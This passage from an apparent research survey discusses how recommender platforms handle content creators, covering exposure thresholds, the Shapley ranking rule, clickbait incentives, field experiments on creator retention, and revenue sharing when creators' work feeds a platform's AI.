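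The platform also has to search over sets of creators. Twenty creators form about a million possible sets, and 100 form about 10³⁰. Ben-Porat and Torkan show that the problem is NP-hard even when the platform knows everything in advance. They also give a faster algorithm, but its guarantee is relative to only 63% of the best achievable welfare, and its running time grows with the fifth power of the number of creators.

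A later paper, *Bandits with Single-Peaked Preferences and Limited Resources* (Ben-Porat, Keinan and Torkan, 2025), makes a similar search much easier by assuming that creators can be put in an order, for instance from left-wing to right-wing, such that each user's enjoyment rises up to a favourite point and falls after it. Each user's best match is then the nearest chosen creator on one side of that point or the other, so an algorithm can build the best set from left to right without trying every combination. With K creators, U users and a budget of B, this takes on the order of K²(U + B) steps, or about 20 million for 100 creators, 1,000 users and a budget of 1,000.

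However, this paper solves a different problem, in which the platform pays a fixed cost for each creator it uses and creators never leave. Every user can then have the best of the chosen creators, whereas an exposure threshold can force the platform to send some users to a worse match. Those forced matches break the left-to-right method, at least in its present form. Tastes in music or video also rarely fit on one line. The result is still a reason to look for structure in users' preferences.

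A platform could instead estimate the value of creators one at a time. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix estimates the engagement it would lose if it removed an item and the recommender showed the next-best alternative. For rows of titles on the home page, the estimates explained about 82% of the variation in losses across 11 A/B tests. Such estimates are close to what a platform needs before subsidizing a creator, though engagement is a flawed measure of welfare. They can also mislead when two creators are close substitutes, because users may lose little if either one leaves but a lot if both do.

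### Fairness to creators

Neither threshold model counts creators' own welfare, only the utility they provide to users. A creator who misses the threshold by one view counts for no more than one who gets none. Mladenov and colleagues defend this as fair on utilitarian grounds, because any creator with enough effect on user welfare stays, however small the audience. They contrast it with approaches that guarantee every creator exposure and then maximize user welfare within that constraint. Such guarantees need careful design because they can cause the kind of waste that makes "always keep everyone" fail.

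The objection is that creators are people with livelihoods. In the example with two nearly equal creators, the best policy eventually gives one the whole audience and the other nothing, even though users would barely notice the difference in quality. Someone who thinks creators' interests matter in their own right has to include them in the objective.

Zhan, Christakopoulou and colleagues (2021) do this in a simulation in *Towards Content Provider Aware Recommender Systems*. Their recommender maximises a weighted combination of the user's utility and the recommended creator's "uplift", which is how much being recommended changes that creator's satisfaction. In their model, less established creators react more strongly to neglect, so a recommendation can do more for them than for an established one. But the designer still has to choose the weight. Zhan and colleagues also infer a creator's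 utility from behaviour such as uploading or staying, which has the same weakness as inferring a user's welfare from clicks, because a creator who depends on the platform for income may keep uploading while miserable.

### Field evidence on exposure and creators

Few field experiments have tested whether more exposure keeps creators on a platform, and none appears to have found a level of exposure below which they leave. In *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure*, Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026) say controlled studies are scarce in general because access to data is restricted and the studies are hard to run. Creators are also hard to study with an ordinary A/B test, according to *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (2022), because the test divides users into two groups but a creator's audience falls into both, and because creators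 take time to react.

The most direct evidence on retention comes from LinkedIn. *Feedback Shaping* (Tu, Lo and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments that avoided the problem by sampling members and changing their connections' feeds. The new ranking gave extra weight to posts by people who could expect little feedback, and LinkedIn set the weight so that readers' engagement didn't suffer. The number of creators who remained active from one period to the next rose by 5.26% (p = 0.02). A more personalised version added another 3.5%, but that could be chance (p = 0.19). The measure also counts temporary breaks from posting as departures, whereas departures in Ben-Porat's models are permanent.

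Facebook found a much smaller response. In *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (2022), Lada, Liu and colleagues report that the company showed posts by a random 2% of producers to more of their followers. Those producers got 26% more likes and 9% more comments, but they posted only 0.19% more. The paper doesn't report how many left. One possible reason for the gap is that LinkedIn aimed its extra exposure at people who were getting little feedback, while Facebook chose producers at random.

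*User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (2024) reports a three-week live test of a ranking method that takes creators' incentives into account. The number of creators active each day rose by 0.17% among those with more than 1,000 followers and by 0.06% among the rest. For the larger creators, the effect went from −0.2% in the first week to +0.48% in the third, so it might have been larger in a longer test.

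It is also unclear what should count toward a threshold. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Creator-Side Recommender System*, point out that creators on Kwai, a short-video app, can see likes and comments but not how long people watched. Creators who receive more likes and comments are more likely to post again. Giving a creator views from uninterested users, as in the examples with two creators, might meet a threshold but do little to encourage the creator to keep posting.

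LinkedIn's data also cast doubt on a sharp threshold. The probability that a member posts again rises with feedback, steeply at first and then more slowly. This is a correlation, but if feedback causes the increase, a platform may do better to give a little more feedback to many creators who get almost none than to lift a few of them over a threshold. Both LinkedIn and Facebook built ranking systems that score each creator by an estimate of how much extra feedback would increase their posting. These systems don't need to know any thresholds or search through sets of creators. But they favor creators who would post more if encouraged, and those aren't necessarily the creators users would miss.

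## Choosing a ranking rule when creators adapt to it

In the exposure-threshold models, creators either keep making the same content or leave. Real creators can also change what they make, and the ranking rule gives them a reason to. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers*, Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz (2018) asked which rules still work well when creators respond this way.

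### A game between creators

In their model, each creator picks one item from a list of items they could make. Every user has a satisfaction level between 0 and 1 for each item. The ranking rule (the paper's "mediator") takes the items on offer and sets each user's probability of seeing each one, or of seeing nothing. A creator earns one point per view, whether or not the user likes the item.

In a pure Nash equilibrium, each creator chooses one item, and no creator could get more views by switching while the others keep theirs. "Pure" means that creators don't randomise. If a game has no such equilibrium, at least one creator always has a reason to switch.

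The paper's example has two creators and three users. Creator 1 can make item A or item B, and creator 2 can only make item C.

| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item A (creator 1) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Item B (creator 1) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Item C (creator 2) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Suppose the platform shows each user the best available item. If creator 1 makes B, only user 3 sees it, and the users' total satisfaction is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.6. If creator 1 makes A, users 2 and 3 both see it, and the total is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 2.0. Creator 1 makes A because the rule gives it two views instead of one. Each user still sees the best available item, but their total satisfaction is 0.6 lower than if creator 1 had made B.

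### The Shapley rule

Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz propose a rule based on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly. Imagine that the creators join the platform in a random order, and that each gets credit for how much they raise the user's best available satisfaction on joining. A creator's average credit over all possible orders becomes the probability that the user sees their item. The rule is easy to run:

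1. Draw a bar at random between 0 and 1.
2. If no item satisfies the user at least that much, show nothing.
3. Otherwise, pick at random among the items that reach the bar, with equal chances.

For user 3, the items on offer are B (0.9) and C (0.1). The bar is above 0.9 in 10% of cases, and the user sees nothing. It falls between 0.1 and 0.9 in 80% of cases, and the user sees B. In the remaining 10%, both items reach the bar and a coin flip decides which one the user sees. User 3 therefore sees B 85% of the time and C 5% of the time.

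Under this rule, creator 1 expects 1.6 views from B and 0.7 from A, so B is now the better choice. B earns views from users 1 and 2 even though both slightly prefer C. The users' total is 2.145, which is more than 2.0 but well short of 2.6. Of the 0.455 shortfall, 0.34 comes from showing nothing and the rest from sometimes showing the second-best item.

However, the example doesn't single out the Shapley rule. Another rule in the paper always shows something, with probabilities proportional to satisfaction. It would also lead creator 1 to make B, and users would get about 2.43. The argument against that rule is that it has no equilibrium in some other games.

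### Why a fair and stable rule must sometimes show nothing

The paper sets four fairness conditions:

- A user never sees an item that gives them zero satisfaction.
- Two items that satisfy a user equally have the same chance of being shown to that user.
- The probabilities for one user don't depend on which other users are on the platform.
- The user's favourite item has a higher chance than any item they like less.

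Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz prove that no rule can meet all four, guarantee a pure Nash equilibrium in every game and always show something.

Their proof uses a game like rock-paper-scissors. Two creators can each make any of three items. Each item fully satisfies one of three users, half satisfies another and does nothing for the third, with a different user in each role for each item. If the platform shows each user the better item for them, then B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, each time by two users to one. A creator who is behind or tied can always gain by switching to the item that beats the other creator's, so they never settle. The proof shows that if a rule always shows an item, it can give such games an equilibrium only by flipping a coin between the two creators for every user, which breaks the fourth condition.

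With the Shapley rule, it is an equilibrium in this game for the two creators to offer any two different items. Each creator expects 1.25 views, and copying the other would cut that to 0.75. More generally, creators who keep making changes that gain them views will always reach an equilibrium. The Shapley rule is also the only one that meets the fairness conditions, guarantees an equilibrium and shows an item with a probability equal to the user's satisfaction with the best item.

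This matters more to platforms that need the guarantee, which covers every possible game, including ones built to cycle. A platform might reasonably prefer a rule that fills every slot and accept that some creators will keep changing topics.

### What users can lose

The guarantee also provides little assurance about user satisfaction. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz divide the best total satisfaction that any rule and any choice of items could achieve by the total in the worst equilibrium. If seeing nothing is worth zero to users, this ratio has no upper limit under either the Shapley rule or the best-item rule.

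Suppose a creator with no competitors can make either a niche item that one user values at 1 or a bland item that two other users value at 0.01 each. Under the best-item rule, the bland item gets two views and the niche item gets one, so the creator makes the bland item and users get a total value of 0.02 instead of 1. The Shapley rule fixes this case because the bland item now gets only 0.02 expected views, compared with 1 for the niche item. But if 110 users value the bland item at 0.01 each, it gets 1.1 expected views and the creator makes it. The rule then shows it to each of them only 1% of the time, for a total value of 0.011. Always showing it would have given them 1.1.

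The paper shows that the ratio is at most 4 when seeing nothing is the best outcome for users and worth 1, and numerical calculations put the limit at 1.76. This case fits the paper's own example of adverts that interrupt someone using an app, and it would also fit many push notifications. Designers of video feeds or search pages can't rely on the bound, because people go there to see something.

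### Whether creators reach an equilibrium

In *Content Provider Dynamics and Coordination in Recommendation Ecosystems*, Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz (2020) model creators who each choose a topic on a platform that shows readers the highest-quality content on the topic they want. If creators take turns making changes that benefit them, they always reach a pure Nash equilibrium, but this can take exponentially many changes. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm for computing an equilibrium directly, which a platform could use to coordinate creators.

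The machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2020 and published its four reviews. The reviewers found the mathematics solid but doubted the behavioural assumptions. One asked why creators wouldn't cover several topics and see how each did. Another pointed out that creators would need to know a great deal about demand to make the assumed changes, and called the exponential result "somewhat meaningless". Two noted that the result is exponential only if the number of topics grows with the number of creators. The meta-reviewer recommended acceptance but still had a "strong worry" about the assumptions after the authors' reply.

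More important for a designer, reviewers also object that the results are about creators' payoffs and don't address the quality of what users see. Stability alone doesn't help users, as the three-user example shows, where the outcome worth 2.0 is stable.

Later work supports the doubts about how creators behave. *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* simulates five creators and five users, one of whom has tastes in between those of the other four. In the game's only pure equilibrium, each creator serves a different user, which is also the best outcome for users. But the simulated creators don't reach it when they try small changes and keep those that increase their reward. Two stay with the central user, and one hovers between two others and serves neither well. Halving the reward for serving the central user was enough to push creators towards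 the neglected users.

### When the score rewards clickbait

Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz assume that the platform knows how satisfied each user would be. If a platform ranks by engagement instead, creators also have a reason to raise engagement in ways that users dislike, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who choose how much effort to put into quality and into tricks such as clickbait. Both raise engagement, but tricks do so with less effort. Quality raises users' utility while tricks lower it, and users skip content that would leave them worse off.

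Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking can be worse for users than random recommendations. To see how, suppose plain content is worth 1 to a user, each unit of quality adds 1, each unit of tricks subtracts 1, and tricks take creators almost no effort. Under engagement ranking, creators add tricks until users are nearly indifferent between watching and leaving, so users get about 0. Under random recommendations, neither tricks nor quality wins extra views, so creators make plain content and users get 1. Engagement ranking can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality would.

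In the model, creators who add tricks also have to add quality to keep users from refusing the content. Immorlica and colleagues found the same positive correlation between tricks and quality in Twitter data. A crackdown on clickbait that makes tricks harder to produce could therefore lower the average quality of what people consume. Ranking by quality would avoid this problem, but they call it an idealised benchmark because platforms often can't observe quality separately from tricks.

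### Randomness and rewards for effort

Even with a good measure of satisfaction, the designer must choose how strongly the ranking favours the best match. A common rule shows creator i's content to a user with probability proportional to exp(sᵢ/τ), where sᵢ is the predicted match score and τ, the "temperature", controls how random the choice is. If two creators have match scores of 0.9 and 0.5, the better one gets 98% of views at τ = 0.1 and 60% at τ = 1.

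More randomness in ranking can hurt niche creators once creators adapt to it. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* finds that high temperatures, which mean more randomness, encourage content with broad appeal, while low ones encourage creators to specialise. Acharya, Vangala and colleagues (2024), in *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems*, found the same pattern in simulations using real data on films, music and clothing rental. Users and creators both did best at low temperatures. Those simulations assume that the platform already knows everyone's tastes, so they leave out the main reason for randomness, which is to learn those tastes.

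Learning from feedback can also weaken creators' incentive to make good content. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, 2023), creators choose how much effort to put into each new piece of content, and the platform uses past feedback to learn whom to recommend. Standard learning algorithms make smaller updates as data accumulate, so a good video eventually barely changes its creator's future exposure, and creators have little reason to make the effort. If creators value each period at 90% of the one before, production costs are quadratic in effort and the update size is 1/√t, the paper's upper bound on effort is about 0.09 after 10,000 rounds and 0.009 after a million. Hu and colleagues restore effort by changing the algorithm to punish creators for low-quality content. Their theorems don't cover Ben-Porat's bandit algorithms,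 but those also treat the appeal of each creator's content as fixed.

*Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025) models a platform that shows a newcomer to a few viewers and promotes those who clear a bar. Suppose the platform uses ten test viewers, and extra work would raise each viewer's chance of liking a video from 50% to 60%. With a bar of six likes, the work raises the chance of promotion from 38% to 63%. With a bar of one like or ten likes, it changes the chance by less than one percentage point. A bar set too low or too high therefore gives newcomers almost no reason to improve. The platform can also strengthen the incentive with more test views, a larger share of revenue or a bonus for hits.

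### Telling creators what users want

Creators sometimes make the wrong thing because they don't know what users want. For example, a creator might earn 50 from cooking videos and believe that travel videos would earn 40, when they would really earn 80. The creator keeps making cooking videos and never finds out. In *Content Prompting*, Prasad, Mladenov and Boutilier (2023) propose that the platform suggest the new topic and promise a minimum audience for trying it. Creators have to believe the promise, so the platform first builds trust by making promises that are easy to keep.

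In simulations, prompting raised users' average utility over time by about 3% to 11% compared with the best policy without prompts. The simulated cases had at most ten creators and 100 users, and the solver found no workable plan within 12 hours for one with 50 possible types of content. The model assumes that creators' rewards equal users' utility. If creators earned money from engagement, the same prompts could direct them towards clickbait.

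Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Long-Term Welfare in Recommender Systems*, drop the promise and let the platform learn which suggestions to creators work. Their method produced more sustained clicks than methods that adjust exposure or rewards, but language models simulated both the users and the creators. It is still unknown whether real creators would follow the suggestions.

Prompting is part of a wider programme that Boutilier and colleagues, including Guy Tennenholtz (not Ben-Porat's co-author Moshe), set out in their paper on recommender ecosystems. They propose treating the whole recommender as a problem in mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for self-interested participants. The designer first chooses a "social choice function", which states how to weigh users, creators and wider social aims, and then looks for a policy that scores well on that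 function over the long run, given what each party knows and wants. Ben-Porat and Moshe Tennenholtz started from fairness and stability and then worked out the effect on users, which may be why their rule can serve users so poorly. The programme avoids this by putting welfare first, but it's a research agenda, and most of its parts have no tested implementation.

### A live test

The LinkedIn and Facebook experiments measured whether creators posted more. The three-week test in *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* also measured outcomes for users. The short-video platform normally matched each user only with the top 1% of new videos by predicted relevance. The test relaxed this limit for groups of users whose like rate had recently been poor, so that more creators would reach them and notice the demand. To keep the arms from affecting each other,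 each arm paired 3% of creators with 3% of users, who saw only those creators' videos.

Likes per view rose by 1.13%, and the number of topics the average user watched rose by 0.71%. The five largest user groups gained 0.43% in likes per view, while the smallest groups gained 1.36%. These gains are modest but statistically significant, and their distribution mostly fits the theory. The paper presents them as a sign that creators made more content for niche audiences. But the test also changed which videos people saw, which could have raised likes even if creators had changed nothing.

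Platforms also pay creators directly. *Personalized Policy Learning through Discrete Experimentation* (2026) describes a week-long randomised experiment in August 2021, in which a video platform offered users one of four levels of reward points for uploading. The goal was to find the most cost-effective payment for getting more content. A payment per upload doesn't reward quality, so it could repeat the problem with clicks.

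### Creators who can withhold their work from AI

*Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) gives the full analysis of the sharing model from Ben-Porat's 2025 talk. In this model, creators who let the platform's AI use their work receive a fraction ρ of its revenue. Creators and the AI split traffic by quality, and total traffic grows with the quality of human content.

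For given qualities, creator i gains from sharing if

ρ > xᵢ / (xᵢ + X + αS),

where xᵢ is the creator's own quality, X is everyone else's total quality, S is the part of X that they share, and α is how efficiently the AI uses shared content. Large creators have a higher threshold because they lose more traffic to a stronger AI. The threshold also falls as others share, so one creator's decision can set off a chain of others.

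Suppose four equally good creators split 100 visits, with α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.3. Each creator's earnings, before production costs, are:

| | If the creator shares | If the creator withholds |
|---|---|---|
| No one else shares | 25.6 | 25.0 |
| The other three share | 19.2 | 18.2 |

Each creator earns more by sharing, whatever the others do, so all four share and earn 19.2 each. If all four had refused, each would have earned 25. Keinan and Ben-Porat note the resemblance to the prisoner's dilemma. A creators' union that could make its members refuse would change the outcome, but the model doesn't include one.

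The paper's main result is an algorithm for finding a profitable ρ when creators also choose quality. Paying out all the AI revenue always leads to full sharing, but it leaves the platform with none of that revenue. The algorithm therefore tries closely spaced values of ρ. For each, it computes the quality creators would choose if they had to share, checks that none would gain much by withholding, and records the platform's revenue. It can get as close as desired to the best revenue possible with full sharing, in a manageable running time.

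In the simulations, a stronger AI lowered the minimum payment needed for full sharing but raised the payment that maximised the platform's revenue, because better-paid creators make better content and attract more traffic. Creators still earned less when the AI was stronger, and the total quality of their work fell. The platform in this model maximises revenue, not users' welfare. If all creators have the same costs, which rise as a power of quality, total quality keeps increasing as ρ, the share of AI revenue paid to creators, rises to 100%. A designer who cared only about the quality of human content would therefore give creators all of the AI revenue, which is more than a profit-seeking platform would pay.
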